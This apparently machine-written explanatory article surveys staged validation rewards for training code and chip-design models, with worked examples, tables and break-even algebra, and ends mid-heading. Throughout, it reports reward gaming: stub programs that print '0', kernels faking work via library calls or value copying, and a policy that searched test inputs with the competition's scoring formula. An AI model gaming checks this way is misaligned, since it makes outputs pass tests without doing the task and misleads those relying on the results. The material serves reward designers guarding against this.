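# Staged Validation Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Generative Models: Faster Learning and the Gaming of Early Checks

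## What a staged validation reward is

A staged validation reward is a way to score a generative model's outputs during training. Software puts each output through a fixed series of automatic checks, usually from easy to hard, and the score depends on how far the output gets. Researchers use the method for outputs that a machine can judge, mainly computer programs but also formal proofs, GPU code and chip designs. It lets a model start learning before it has produced a fully correct output. However, it also rewards outputs that pass the easy checks and do nothing else, which is much of the reason such rewards are difficult to design.

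### One program and four checks

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) give an example of a kind of answer they often saw while testing code models. The task is to write a Python program that reads a whole number and prints its double. The first line of the answer reads the number and stores it as n. The second and last line, `(n * 2)`, calculates the double but discards it because there is no instruction to print it.

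An automatic judge checks this answer in four steps. First, the parser accepts it because the brackets match and the grammar is sound. Python then successfully compiles it into bytecode, the form its interpreter executes. A stray `return` outside any function would have passed the parser but failed at this step. Next, the judge runs the program with 7 as input, and the program ends without an error. Finally, the judge checks whether the program printed 14, finds no output, and fails it.

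Each of these checks is a *gate*, an automatic pass-or-fail test. The four gates, in order, form a *cascade*, in which an output reaches a gate only after passing all the earlier ones. The model that wrote the program is the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term that here means the model viewed as a probability distribution over possible outputs for a given prompt. The same prompt can therefore produce different programs on different draws. A *sample* is one complete program drawn from the policy and scored. Many papers use the term "rollout" instead.

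The simplest reward is a *binary reward*, which gives a sample 1 for passing every gate and 0 otherwise. The silent program and a page of random characters both get 0. A *staged reward* depends instead on the last gate the sample passed. For a cascade of m gates, the designer sets rising scores s(0), s(1), ..., s(m), and a sample that passes d gates before its first failure receives s(d). The binary reward is the special case in which every score except s(m) is zero.

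Sijwali and Saha use a slightly different cascade. A program earns 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. Passing tests earns the rest, up to 1.0. They chose these steps after counting how programs failed in their own benchmark runs. About 60 percent of the failures printed the wrong thing, about 25 percent printed nothing, and only about 5 percent crashed. The early checks were also far easier than the last one. DeepSeek-6.7B, the best of the three open models they tried, wrote valid Python for 83.4 percent of the problems and passed all the tests for 14.3 percent.

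### How scores train a model

Ordinary training of a language model needs a correct text to copy, and raises the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) in that text. Reinforcement learning needs only a score. The training software gives the model a prompt, has it generate several samples, say eight, and runs each one through the cascade. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that samples scoring above the group's average become more probable and those scoring below it become less probable. The next batch of samples comes from the adjusted model. A sample's score minus the group's average is its *advantage*, which most current methods also rescale.

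The silent program receives only one number for the whole text, and that number doesn't identify the missing print statement. The model improves only if some other sample happens to contain the print statement and scores higher. In *What Broke & Why*, a book-length record of training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) writes that reinforcement learning can amplify what a model already does sometimes but cannot teach from nothing.

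A binary reward reaches that limit immediately on hard problems. If one sample in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125, the correct sample has an advantage of 0.875, and the update has a direction. If none is correct, the scores and their average are all 0, so every advantage is 0. Because the size of the update is proportional to the advantage, the model doesn't change. (Eight correct samples give no signal either, but then there is little left to learn from that prompt.) For a problem that a model solves once in a thousand tries, a group of sixteen samples contains no success about 98 percent of the time. Verma saw the reward in one run stay at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the base model could not do the task.

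On Sijwali and Saha's scale, the same eight failures can get different scores. If five have syntax errors, two crash, and one is the silent program, the syntax errors score 0, the crashes 0.2, and the silent program 0.4. The average is 0.1, so the silent program scores 0.3 above average and the policy shifts toward programs that run.

Such a shift may not lead to correct programs, and one experiment gives reason for caution. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to find a route through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of length ten. The model never found one by chance. Its success rate stayed at zero under plain reinforcement learning and under three methods meant for this kind of difficulty. Two of those methods score intermediate steps by how often a continuation from that point succeeds, so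 without any successes they gave no signal. Compilers and parsers avoid this problem because they accept or reject a program whether or not any sample solves the task.

But Prakash and Buvanesh also gave one method a stronger helper model that could often finish the route. Intermediate steps then received a signal about half the time, but the policy drifted into repeating characters and still solved nothing. Training worked when they added easier graphs, with five branches of length five, and kept the plain right-or-wrong reward. The choice of easy graph mattered, because with graphs of only two branches the model learned to try two branches and stop. So a denser signal does not guarantee progress, and choosing better training problems is an alternative to it.

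### CodeRL and its four scores

*CodeRL* (2022), from Salesforce Research, describes an early and much-cited staged reward for language models that write code. Le, Wang and colleagues objected that existing methods trained models to predict the next token of a reference program, which is a poor substitute for training them to write programs that work. They also objected that these methods didn't use the unit tests that came with each problem, which directly measure whether a program works. They therefore ran every sample against the tests and assigned a fixed score to each of four possible outcomes. The table compares their scores with the binary reward and the later scale, using answers to the doubling task.

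| Outcome | Example answer | Binary reward | Le and colleagues | Sijwali and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | Leaves out a bracket | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Crashes when run | Uses an undefined variable | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Runs, fails a test | Prints nothing | 0 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Runs, fails a test | Prints "Result: 14" | 0 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Passes all tests | Prints "14" | 1 | +1.0 | 1.0 |

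CodeRL uses the same idea as Sijwali and Saha, but its scores are penalties that shrink at each stage rather than credits that grow. The last step accounts for 1.3 of the 2.0 points between CodeRL's worst and best outcomes.

Before using these numbers to train the model, Le and colleagues subtracted the score of a baseline program, the one the model writes when it always picks the most probable next token. If the baseline crashes (−0.6) and a sample only fails a test (−0.3), the difference is +0.3, and training makes that failed sample more probable. Their stated aim was to let the model "explore imperfect programs" as long as those beat the baseline. They measured the effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples for a problem is fully correct. Without the baseline, pass@1 fell from 2.20 to 1.36 percent on APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems.

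The complete system reached 2.69 percent, against 1.82 percent for GPT-J, a model with nearly eight times as many parameters. Those were record figures in 2022, but it is hard to tell from them how much the staged scores contributed. CodeRL also trained a second network, a critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used its predictions to weight individual tokens. The comparison of scoring methods varied the baseline and the critic but not the four scores. Models trained further on the reinforcement signal alone got worse, so Le and colleagues mixed it in equal parts with ordinary next-token training.

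By 2025, staged validation rewards were also being used in chip design and formal proof. *ChipSeek* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checks a circuit description for syntax, then function, then whether it can become a physical circuit, and finally power, delay and area. *Re:Form* (2025) rewards specifications that a program verifier finds consistent with the code. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to GPU code, training a model on feedback from compilation, correctness tests and running time.

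### Pass-rate rewards, weighted sums and curricula

Several other designs look like staged rewards or share their vocabulary, but evidence about one does not carry over to another. Staged rewards are most often confused with the *pass-rate reward*, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* as the fraction of tests a program passes. Suppose the doubling task has ten tests, three of them with negative numbers, and a program doubles the absolute value of its input. It passes seven tests, so its pass-rate reward is 0.7, while its binary reward is 0. CodeRL would give it −0.3, the same as the silent program.

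A staged reward counts checks of different kinds that build on one another, since no program can pass a test without running. A pass-rate reward counts checks of one kind within a single gate, in no fixed order, so a program can fail the first test and pass the tenth. Many systems combine the two. Sijwali and Saha give 0.6 plus 0.4 times the pass rate once a program passes any test, so the absolute-value program scores 0.88. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a system that applies a fixed penalty for failing to compile and a penalty scaled by pass rate for wrong output, and gives a speed bonus only to programs that pass every test. Li and colleagues found no reliable gain in final performance from pass-rate rewards over binary ones, but that result may not hold for rewards that give credit for compiling or running.

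A cascade also differs from a weighted sum. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than fifty papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) describe systems that add a score for passing tests to a score for resembling a reference solution. With such a sum, a program that does not run can recover part of the lost reward by resembling the reference. They advise against sums that allow this. In a cascade, a program that does not run cannot earn any score placed after the run gate, because it never gets that far.

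Some papers use "cascade" to describe a training schedule. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), "Cascade RL" means training on one subject area after another, not passing each output through a series of stages. Wang, Li and Cheng (2026), in *DHRCL*, come closer to a staged reward. Their reward always includes the pass rate at full weight, plus a second term, also at full weight, that changes during training: first syntax, then successful execution, then structural similarity to a reference program. The term changes when results on held-out problems stop improving. The same program can therefore earn different scores at different points in training, whereas CodeRL would score it the same throughout. Li and colleagues also tested what they call a "two-stage reward", which is a schedule too, with pass rate for the first 256 training steps and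 binary reward for the remaining 512. Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches by running each chip design through a cascade of checks and reducing the weight on syntax as more designs pass the syntax check.

### Gaming

*Gaming* means earning reward in a way that satisfies the checks but not the purpose behind them. It is also called reward hacking or specification gaming. The standard example, retold in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is a boat-racing video game. The designers rewarded the learning program for collecting items as well as for winning the race. It learned to circle in a small area, picking up the same items over and over, and never finished the course.

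The items in that game were like early gates in a cascade because they rewarded the policy for something short of the goal. The survey concludes that every term added to a reward gives the policy another way to exploit it, so sparse rewards are harder to game. Verma, who recommended graded scores to fix training runs that receive no reward signal, reaches the same view from practice.

The comparison that makes staged rewards useful can also reinforce failures. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed output should never receive a positive signal, and shows that comparison with a group average gives it one whenever it scores above that average. Le and colleagues had designed their baseline to do exactly that. Both positions make sense, for different failures. The silent program is one print statement away from correct, and a policy that writes more programs like it will probably soon write one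 that prints. But a program that prints "0" whatever the input would score at least 0.6 on Sijwali and Saha's scale, above the silent program that had worked out the right answer. Anyone who adds a gate has to work out whether its credit will mostly lead the policy toward full solutions or away from them.

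## Choosing the gates and putting them in order

Designers put gates in order for two reasons. Running the checks that need the least compute first avoids spending more compute on outputs that would fail anyway. Many later checks also have no meaningful result for an output that failed an earlier one. Whether passing a gate should earn reward is a separate decision, because software can stop at a failed check without rewarding the output for the checks it passed.

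### Cost and dependence

Suppose, using invented figures, that it takes 0.1 seconds to check the syntax of a chip design, 2 seconds to simulate it, and 60 seconds to turn it into a physical circuit. Running all three checks takes 62.1 seconds per design. If the software stops at the first failure, 80 percent of designs pass the syntax check, and half of those pass the simulation, the average time falls to 0.1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 60 = 25.7 seconds. The saving is largest early in training, when most designs fail.

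If two gates could go in either order, the one that takes less time per rejected output should go first. That time is c / (1 − p), where c is the time the check takes on each output and p is the share of outputs that pass it. A slow check can therefore belong ahead of a fast one that almost every output passes. The rule assumes that the results of the two checks are independent.

When one check depends on another, there is usually less choice about their order. A simulator can't run a design that doesn't compile. Other checks return a misleading number for a broken output. A circuit whose output is always zero needs almost no area or power, so it would beat every working design on both measures. Area and power are useful scores only after an earlier gate has established that the circuit works.

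The order of the gates also determines which outputs earn credit. Tools can often build a physical circuit from a design that computes the wrong thing, so if the build check came before simulation, many wrong designs would earn credit for passing it. Placing it after simulation limits that credit to designs that passed the simulation.

### Three chains for hardware code

ChipSeek, the system from Chen and colleagues, writes Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Icarus Verilog, an open-source compiler, first checks the syntax. If the design compiles, a simulator runs it against a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones. If the design passes every test case, Yosys and OpenROAD attempt synthesis, which turns the description into a network of physical components. A design can pass the simulation and still fail synthesis,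 because Verilog includes instructions, such as opening a file, that have no counterpart in a circuit. Finally, the design gets separate scores for power, delay and area. Each score is the reference design's value divided by the new design's value, so a circuit with half the reference area scores 2.

Together, stopping at the first failure and running many evaluations in parallel cut the time for calculating rewards by 93.5 percent. Chen and colleagues still list the time reward evaluation takes among their system's main limitations.

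*EARL* (Shi and Gao, 2025) puts an interface check between the syntax and function checks. The module's name and its ports (the named connections to the rest of the chip) must match the specification, and a partial match earns partial credit. A circuit with a misnamed port may compile on its own, but a testbench written for the specified ports can't connect to it. The last gate uses eqy, a Yosys tool that tries to prove that a design behaves like a reference implementation on every input, not just the ones chosen for a testbench.

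A testbench can cover only a tiny fraction of a design's possible inputs. *Alpha-RTL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model afresh on one design at a time to make that design smaller and faster, checking syntax first, then simulation, then synthesis. One target, a unit of the open-source XuanTie C910 processor, takes two 24-bit numbers and a one-bit mode setting, which gives 2^49, or about 563 trillion, possible inputs. The testbench compares each new design with the original on about 1,050 of them, including edge cases such as all zeros and all ones. The best design passed every comparison and cut the product of area and delay by 59.4 percent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests does not prove the design correct, and they name an eqy check as the natural next step.

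| Gate | Used by | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | All three | The compiler accepts the text | What the circuit does |
| Interface | Shi and Gao | The name and ports match the specification | Everything inside the module |
| Simulation | Chen and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Correct outputs for the tested inputs | All other inputs; errors in the testbench |
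| Equivalence | Shi and Gao | The same behavior as the reference | Whether the reference is right |
| Synthesis | Chen and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Tools can build a circuit from the design | How good the circuit is |
| Power, delay, area | Chen and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Estimated quality relative to the reference | Quality with other tools or on a real chip |

Even the strongest gate depends on material that may contain mistakes. Shi and Gao had GPT-4 write the problem descriptions, reference designs and testbenches. They kept only designs that compiled, passed their testbench and passed grading by a second language model. If a reference design doesn't match its description but still passes those filters, eqy will reject correct designs and accept wrong ones. For ChipSeek, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write the testbenches and asked for at least ten cases in each. They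 kept only the pairs in which the existing design passed its testbench. This removes testbenches that are too strict for that design but may miss ones that are too lenient.

### Whether a gate deserves credit

To decide whether passing a gate should earn any reward, it helps to ask whether passing it raises the chance of final success and whether a *stub* can pass it. A stub is an output that reliably passes early gates without attempting the task, such as a program that prints "0" whatever the input.

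A designer can't answer the first question by drawing a few hundred samples from the untrained policy and comparing the success rate among those that passed a gate with the rate among all samples. Every successful sample has passed every gate, so the rate can only stay the same or rise along the cascade, and it would rise even for a gate that rejected failures at random.

A better method is to look at the failures, since credit for a gate matters mainly for samples that pass it and fail later. The designer returns each failed sample to the untrained model with its error message, allows one retry, and counts how many become correct. If retries succeed no more often for samples that passed the gate than for samples that didn't, the gate probably doesn't measure progress. For the second question, the designer writes a stub by hand and runs it on every prompt.

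The table shows invented results for 400 samples, eight for each of 50 short programming problems. The "one hidden input" gate runs the program on an input that isn't in the prompt.

| Gate | Samples that pass | Correct among these | Fail at the next gate | Of these, fixed on one retry | Problems on which a stub passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 5% | 60 | 3 (5%) | – |
| Parses | 340 | 6% | 100 | 6 (6%) | 50 of 50 |
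| Runs without an error | 240 | 8% | 40 | 10 (25%) | 50 of 50 |
| Prints something | 200 | 10% | 150 | 6 (4%) | 50 of 50 |
| Right for one hidden input | 50 | 40% | 30 | 9 (30%) | 3 of 50 |
| Right for all inputs | 20 | 100% | – | – | 0 of 50 |

The retries suggest that not every gate is useful, even though the "correct among these" column rises steadily. Parsing hardly matters, because programs that parse and then crash are about as hard to fix as programs that don't parse. Programs that run but print nothing are much easier to fix, since many of them lack only a print statement. Programs that print a wrong answer are harder to fix than those that print nothing, so credit for printing would favor the less promising failures.

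Based on these figures, the hidden-input gate should carry credit and the printing gate should not. Running without an error is a mixed case because it marks real progress, but any stub can do it. The designer could give it a very small credit (the next section covers sizes) or tighten it, for example by also requiring that the output change when the input does. Parsing can stay in the cascade as a filter, since it takes almost no compute.

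Small counts limit how much such a table can show. With 10 fixes in 40 retries, the true rate could plausibly be between 14 and 40 percent, and the uncertainty is wider still because samples for the same problem resemble each other. A sample of this size can distinguish a rate of 25 percent from 4 percent, but not 6 percent from 5 percent. The results also describe the policy before training. Once passing a gate earns credit, the policy may start to pass it in new ways, so the designer needs to repeat the retries on later samples.

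For very hard tasks, there may be no successes to count. Zhou and colleagues drew 3,200 samples from an untrained model for the XuanTie unit, and none was functionally correct. A designer can then use easier tasks of the same kind, or count how many retries reach the next gate instead of how many succeed.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used retries in a related way, to choose training tasks. In *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, they looked for tasks that their model failed in four attempts and again in the first round of a further attempt, but solved in a later round after seeing feedback from the checks. They found 1,874 such tasks.

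### Credit for compiling

The model in that work, iCoder-27B, was released in September 2026. It writes hardware code and GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. A coding agent made most of the training decisions within limits that people had set, and it chose opposite reward designs for the two kinds of code.

For kernels, the reward increases with progress. A kernel that fails to compile earns 0.05, one that compiles but gives wrong results earns 0.2, and a correct one earns 0.5, or 1.0 if its speedup is more than 1.05 times. Another gate detects cheating and gives it 0, less than the reward for failing to compile. The agent added this gate after a pilot run in which some outputs produced the right numbers by including a nominal kernel but using the standard library for the computation. Others also produced the right numbers, but launched a kernel that only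 copied values.

A gate that is right for one set of tasks can be wrong for a very similar set. The new gate, which banned library calls, rejected legitimate solutions on KernelBench, a benchmark that lets a program replace only some of the library's operations. The agent therefore limited the ban to tasks whose rules forbid library calls.

For hardware code, a design earns 1 if it passes the official tests and 0 if it fails them, so compiling alone earns nothing. Yang and colleagues reason that compiling gives no evidence of partial progress toward correct behavior, and that the hardware tests offer no graded measure comparable to a kernel's speed. The lack of a graded measure explains why correct designs earn no further bonus. But the reasoning about compiling seems to apply to kernels too, and a kernel that compiles but returns wrong numbers still earns 0.2. Yang and colleagues argue for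 this difference but don't test it by comparing training runs.

A binary reward could also train the model at this stage, because many groups of samples would have contained both passes and failures. The model already scored 82.7 percent on VerilogEval and 64.0 percent on RTLLM, two hardware benchmarks, and the agent began with tasks that the model solved more than half the time.

The agent also found that the final gate sometimes passed designs it had not finished checking. Some testbenches stopped early without printing a pass or fail message, and the software counted any run without a failure message as a pass. The agent replaced this with a "fail-closed" rule, under which only an explicit pass message earns 1.

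Some missing verdicts, however, have nothing to do with the design. One testbench tried to open a missing input file before it reached the design, and in another case the simulator was the wrong version. If the failure is on a fixed list of such problems, the software runs the check again. If there is still no verdict, it records −1, a marker outside the normal range of 0 to 1, and leaves the sample out of the group's average, its standard deviation and the update.

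The simpler alternatives are worse, as a group of eight designs shows. Suppose one passes, three fail and four have no verdict. Without the four, the average score is 0.25. If −1 counted as an ordinary score, the average would fall to −0.375, and training would reinforce the three wrong designs because they scored above it. Scoring the four as 0 would penalize designs that nobody had checked. Giving them 0.25 would leave the average unchanged but reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.33. Since the method divides by the standard deviation, the passing design's advantage would grow from 1.5 to 2.3 for no good reason.

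The fixed list matters because the policy can cause some of these failures itself. A timeout can come from an endless loop in a design as well as from an overloaded server. If every timeout counted as a missing verdict, the policy could avoid low scores by writing designs that never finish.

Many other projects, including CodeRL and SecureCodeRL, reward compiling or parsing. Zhou and colleagues give a small reward even to designs that do not compile. Their syntax score is normally 1 / (1 + n) for n error messages, so a design with one error scores 0.5 and a design with four scores 0.2. The policy therefore scores higher with each error it removes, although it could also reduce errors by writing less code.

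The most direct evidence on whether such credit helps comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained one version of ChipSeek several times, each time without one of its rewards. Removing the reward for correct function lowered pass@1 from the full system's 71.36 percent by 14.31 points, while removing the reward for syntax lowered it by only 0.45. The published percentages are consistent with 44 designs sampled ten times each, in which case 0.45 points is two samples out of 440. The model had little left to learn from the syntax reward, because about 80 percent of its designs compiled before reinforcement learning began. A design must also compile to earn the function reward.

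Easy rewards can still be useful. Removing the format reward, which is given for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked blocks, lowered performance by 10 points. Chen and colleagues also tested keeping the weights of the easy rewards constant. Normally, a check's weight shrinks as more samples pass it, falling to about 0.1 when 90 percent of recent samples pass. With constant weights, pass@5 fell from 84.1 to 72.5 percent, a difference of about five designs. A policy whose output usually compiles seems to gain little from credit for compiling, and may lose something if that credit stays at full size.

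### Five rewards trained separately

A more systematic comparison appeared in May 2026. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained the same models on one kind of reward at a time. They used DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder 7B, two diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. The five rewards were:

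- **Format:** 1 if software can extract any code from the answer.
- **Syntax:** 1 if the code parses.
- **Static check:** the score from Pylint, a program that looks for problems such as undefined names and unused variables without running the code. Code that does not parse never reaches Pylint.
- **Similarity:** how closely the code's words and structure match a reference solution.
- **Tests:** the code's pass rate.

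Training used problems that models rarely solve. Each update compared ten samples per problem, and all runs used the same settings. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues drew three samples per problem and counted the problem as solved only if all three passed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and on the harder LiveCodeBench.

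| Training reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Static check | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking was the most reliable of the rewards that don't run the code. Static checking also shortened DiffuCoder's time per sample from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds. The syntax reward did badly on DiffuCoder, which fits the view that parsing alone is weak evidence of correctness.

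The comparison has no row for the models before this training, so it can't show which rewards helped and which did harm. DiffuCoder's format reward came close to its maximum very quickly, and once every sample earns a reward, the model can't learn anything more from it. The model trained on format may therefore have stayed close to its starting point. If so, static checking added about two points on HumanEval, or three problems, and training on tests lowered the score by eleven points. But the syntax reward also levels off early, and the model trained on it ended 13 points below the one trained on format. Each result comes from a single random seed, so some of these gaps could be chance.

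Adding the rewards together had opposite effects on the two models. On LiveCodeBench, DiffuCoder fell from 14.9 percent with tests alone to between 8.4 and 10.8 percent with various mixtures, while Dream-Coder rose from 3.6 to 11.1 percent with all five rewards. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the easy rewards can dominate the total without improving correctness. That can't be the whole explanation, because any reward that every sample earns cancels out when training subtracts the group's average. These mixtures are only indirect evidence about cascades because they were sums.

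Static checks can pass a program that doesn't attempt the task, a weakness that a stub test would reveal. Under Pylint's default rules, for example, a program that only prints "0" gets full marks if it begins with a one-line docstring. A designer who rewards the Pylint score would need another gate to check that the program attempts the task.

### Tasks with no natural gates

Engineers built compilers and testbenches for other work, but many tasks have no existing tool for checking partial progress. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, faced this problem with Kaggle competitions, in which a program must load data, train a model and submit predictions. The natural reward is the score of the predictions, but then a program whose only mistake is saving its results in the wrong place earns no more than one that fails on its first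 line.

The gates are progress markers added to each program. The policy, a model with 3 billion parameters, writes the program. A copy of the same model that is not updated during training inserts print statements after the main steps, such as one that prints "loaded data". The software runs the modified program and searches its output for the expected messages. A program that fails completely gets −10, and each message found adds 0.1. A program that produces a valid submission gets its competition score, usually between −1 and 1.

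A separate copy inserts the markers because a policy that inserted its own could earn credit by printing the messages without doing the steps. This may not be enough, since the search covers only the program's output, and the policy's own code could print the same words. A designer could make this harder by having the separate copy include in each message a random code chosen after the policy has finished writing.

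A marker is also weaker evidence than a successful compile. It shows that the program reached a certain line, but not that the step before that line was done well. A program could load the training data, ignore it and still earn the credit for loading. The same retry test applies here. If programs that load the data are no easier to fix than programs that do not, the marker is not worth rewarding.

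Yang and colleagues compared training with and without markers on three example tasks. Average scores, excluding marker credits, rose faster and leveled off sooner with markers. One run on a plant-image task never produced a valid program, a failure they saw more often without markers. Markers did not remove the need for some initial success, however. The main experiment used twelve competitions for which the untrained model had already produced at least one valid program in 128 attempts.

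Rewarding only the final score had not kept the policy on task either. In one competition, programs had to pick out the phrase in a tweet that expressed its sentiment. Instead of training a model, the policy learned to implement the competition's scoring formula and search the test input for the highest-scoring phrase.

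## Setting the score for each stage

Once the gates are in order, the designer has to decide how many points each one is worth. A little algebra shows what those numbers do. A sample that passes d of the m gates scores s(d), which equals the starting score s(0) plus one step for each gate it passed. A sample collects the step for gate k only if it passes at least k gates. If P(k) is the chance of that, the average score over many samples is:

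expected reward = s(0) + [s(1) − s(0)] × P(1) + [s(2) − s(1)] × P(2) + … + [s(m) − s(m−1)] × P(m)

So the designer is really choosing the steps. Each step is the price that training puts on one gate's pass rate.

In the gate table, 85 percent of the 400 invented samples parsed, 60 percent ran, 50 percent printed something and 5 percent were correct. Sijwali and Saha's scale adds 0.2 for each of the first three stages and 0.4 for the last. If we ignore their extra credit for passing some of the tests, the average reward is 0.17 + 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.41, of which correct answers contribute only 0.02. A policy that printed "0" every time would average 0.60 without solving anything. Doubling the share of correct programs, by fixing programs that already print, would add 0.02, the same as raising the share that parse from 85 to 95 percent.

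### When a stub beats an honest attempt

Suppose a program that crashes or fails earlier scores 0, one that runs but gives a wrong answer scores s, and a correct one scores 1. A stub always runs and is always wrong, so it earns s. An honest attempt succeeds with chance p, crashes with chance c, and otherwise gives a wrong answer. Its average score is p + s(1 − p − c). Subtracting the stub's score leaves p(1 − s) − sc, so the attempt comes out ahead only if:

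p / c > s / (1 − s)

Wrong answers drop out because they score the same as the stub. The stub's whole advantage is that it never crashes.

In the invented samples, 5 percent were correct and 40 percent failed to run. With s = 0.2, an attempt earns 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.16 on average, less than the 0.20 the stub earns. By the same rule, the largest safe credit is p / (p + c), which is 0.11 here.

That figure is an average over 50 problems, and the policy can treat each problem differently. On a problem it never solves, p is 0 and the stub scores higher for any credit above zero. These are also the problems where a designer most wants to give partial credit. No choice of s removes this conflict, but a smaller s reduces the number of problems affected. To match the stub's score, an attempt needs one success for every four crashes when s = 0.2, and one for every 49 when s = 0.02.

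A policy can also do both by wrapping an attempt in a Python error handler that prints "0" when something goes wrong, so the program doesn't crash on ordinary errors. This earns about p + s(1 − p), which is more than the stub earns whenever p is above zero. But a policy may find the plain stub first, because it is much shorter and doesn't depend on the problem.

The rule compares average scores at one moment. It doesn't predict how fast a policy will move toward the stub, or whether the policy will learn to solve the problem first. A later section describes an experiment with a credit of 0.2.

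### Three published scales

For scores that don't run from 0 to 1, the number of successes an attempt needs per crash is the gap between the scores for a wrong answer and a crash, divided by the gap between the scores for a correct answer and a wrong one. The table applies this formula to Sijwali and Saha's system and two others. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing fast programs, and *Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) describes one for writing code with unfamiliar libraries.

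| Outcome | Sijwali and Saha | Jing and colleagues | Kadam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not parse or compile | 0 | 0 (−0.05 if there is no code) | 0 |
| Crashes when run | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 (0.1 if an import fails) |
| Runs, no output | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Runs, wrong output | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.7 if the type is right |
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.15 to 1.26, by speed | 1.0 |
| Successes needed per 100 crashes | 100 | 100 (slow) to 4 (fast) | 133 |
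| Successes needed per 100 failures to compile | 150 | 200 (slow) to 9 (fast) | 233 |

The invented samples contain about 12 successes for every 100 programs that fail to run. That ratio would be too low on every scale except Jing and colleagues', where it would be high enough only if the correct programs are fast.

Sijwali and Saha's full reward is 0.6 times the score in the table plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, which scans for risky code. Multiplying by 0.6 doesn't change the ratio, but the security score gives the stub another advantage. A program that only prints "0" contains nothing for Bandit to flag, while a real attempt at the task might contain code that it flags.

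Sijwali and Saha's experiment is too small to show whether the scale works. They tested a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning, it wrote valid Python for 9 of them. Two versions trained with reinforcement learning did so for 3 and 5, and a third, which continued from an earlier run, did so for 12. The third passed at least one test on one prompt, and the others passed none. The published average rewards also don't match the published scale. If 45 percent of programs parse and all are free of security warnings, the average should be at least 0.45, but the reported figure is 0.40. The evaluation may have counted only tests passed. They call the study a pilot and list a comparison with a binary reward among the next steps.

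Jing and colleagues keep the rewards for failure small and use most of the scale to rank correct programs by speed. Each task comes with a simple baseline program and a faster one by an expert. A correct program earns the fraction of the gap between their running times that it closes, plus 0.16 if it beats the baseline and 0.10 if it matches the expert. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2, a correct program that takes 6 seconds closes half the gap and earns 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66. One that takes 12 seconds earns the minimum for correct programs, 0.15.

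That minimum guarantees that a correct program outscores a wrong one, but only by 0.05. On tasks where the policy can write only slow solutions, attempts must therefore succeed as often as they crash to outscore a stub on average. Adding 0.35 to the score of every correct program would lower the requirement from 100 successes per 100 crashes to about 13, and would still rank correct programs by speed.

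In their experiment, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, went from solving 11.1 percent of 306 test tasks to 54.6 percent. Without the graded scores for failures, it reached only 39.5 percent. But a plain binary reward, which doesn't grade failures either, reached 50.0 percent, so the lower figure isn't strong evidence for grading them. Removing the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert lowered the result to 39.9 percent, and removing the 0.16 bonus lowered it to 40.5 percent, although neither bonus affects failed programs. All three removals caused nearly the same drop, and each figure comes from one training run, so chance differences between runs could explain much of it. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show that each part is necessary. The effect on speed is easier to explain. About 85 percent of the correct programs beat the baseline, compared with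 63 percent under the binary reward.

Kadam's scale gives stubs the most credit. A program that returns any object of the expected type scores 0.7. Kadam also adds up to 0.1 for agreement, in proportion to the share of the group's 16 samples that return the same output. Kadam presents this as a partial remedy for credit that goes to wrong programs, but 16 identical stubs would receive the full 0.1.

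Even so, the policy doesn't seem to have settled on stubs, since only 8.1 percent of the programs that returned the right type gave an output that differed from the reference. One likely reason is that attempts succeeded often enough, as the untrained model already solved 28.5 percent of the problems and training began with tasks that need a single library call.

With a binary reward, Kadam's system solved 34.2 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the full reward. The binary version also lacked the agreement bonus and a bonus for concise code, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graded scores. However, a simpler version of the system solved 52.7 percent with the graded scores but without those bonuses, the sequence from easy to hard tasks, or the library of reusable code patterns. The graded scores therefore probably account for most of the difference.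 A scale that looks risky under the break-even rule can work well if the policy starts with a reasonable success rate.

### Making later tests worth more

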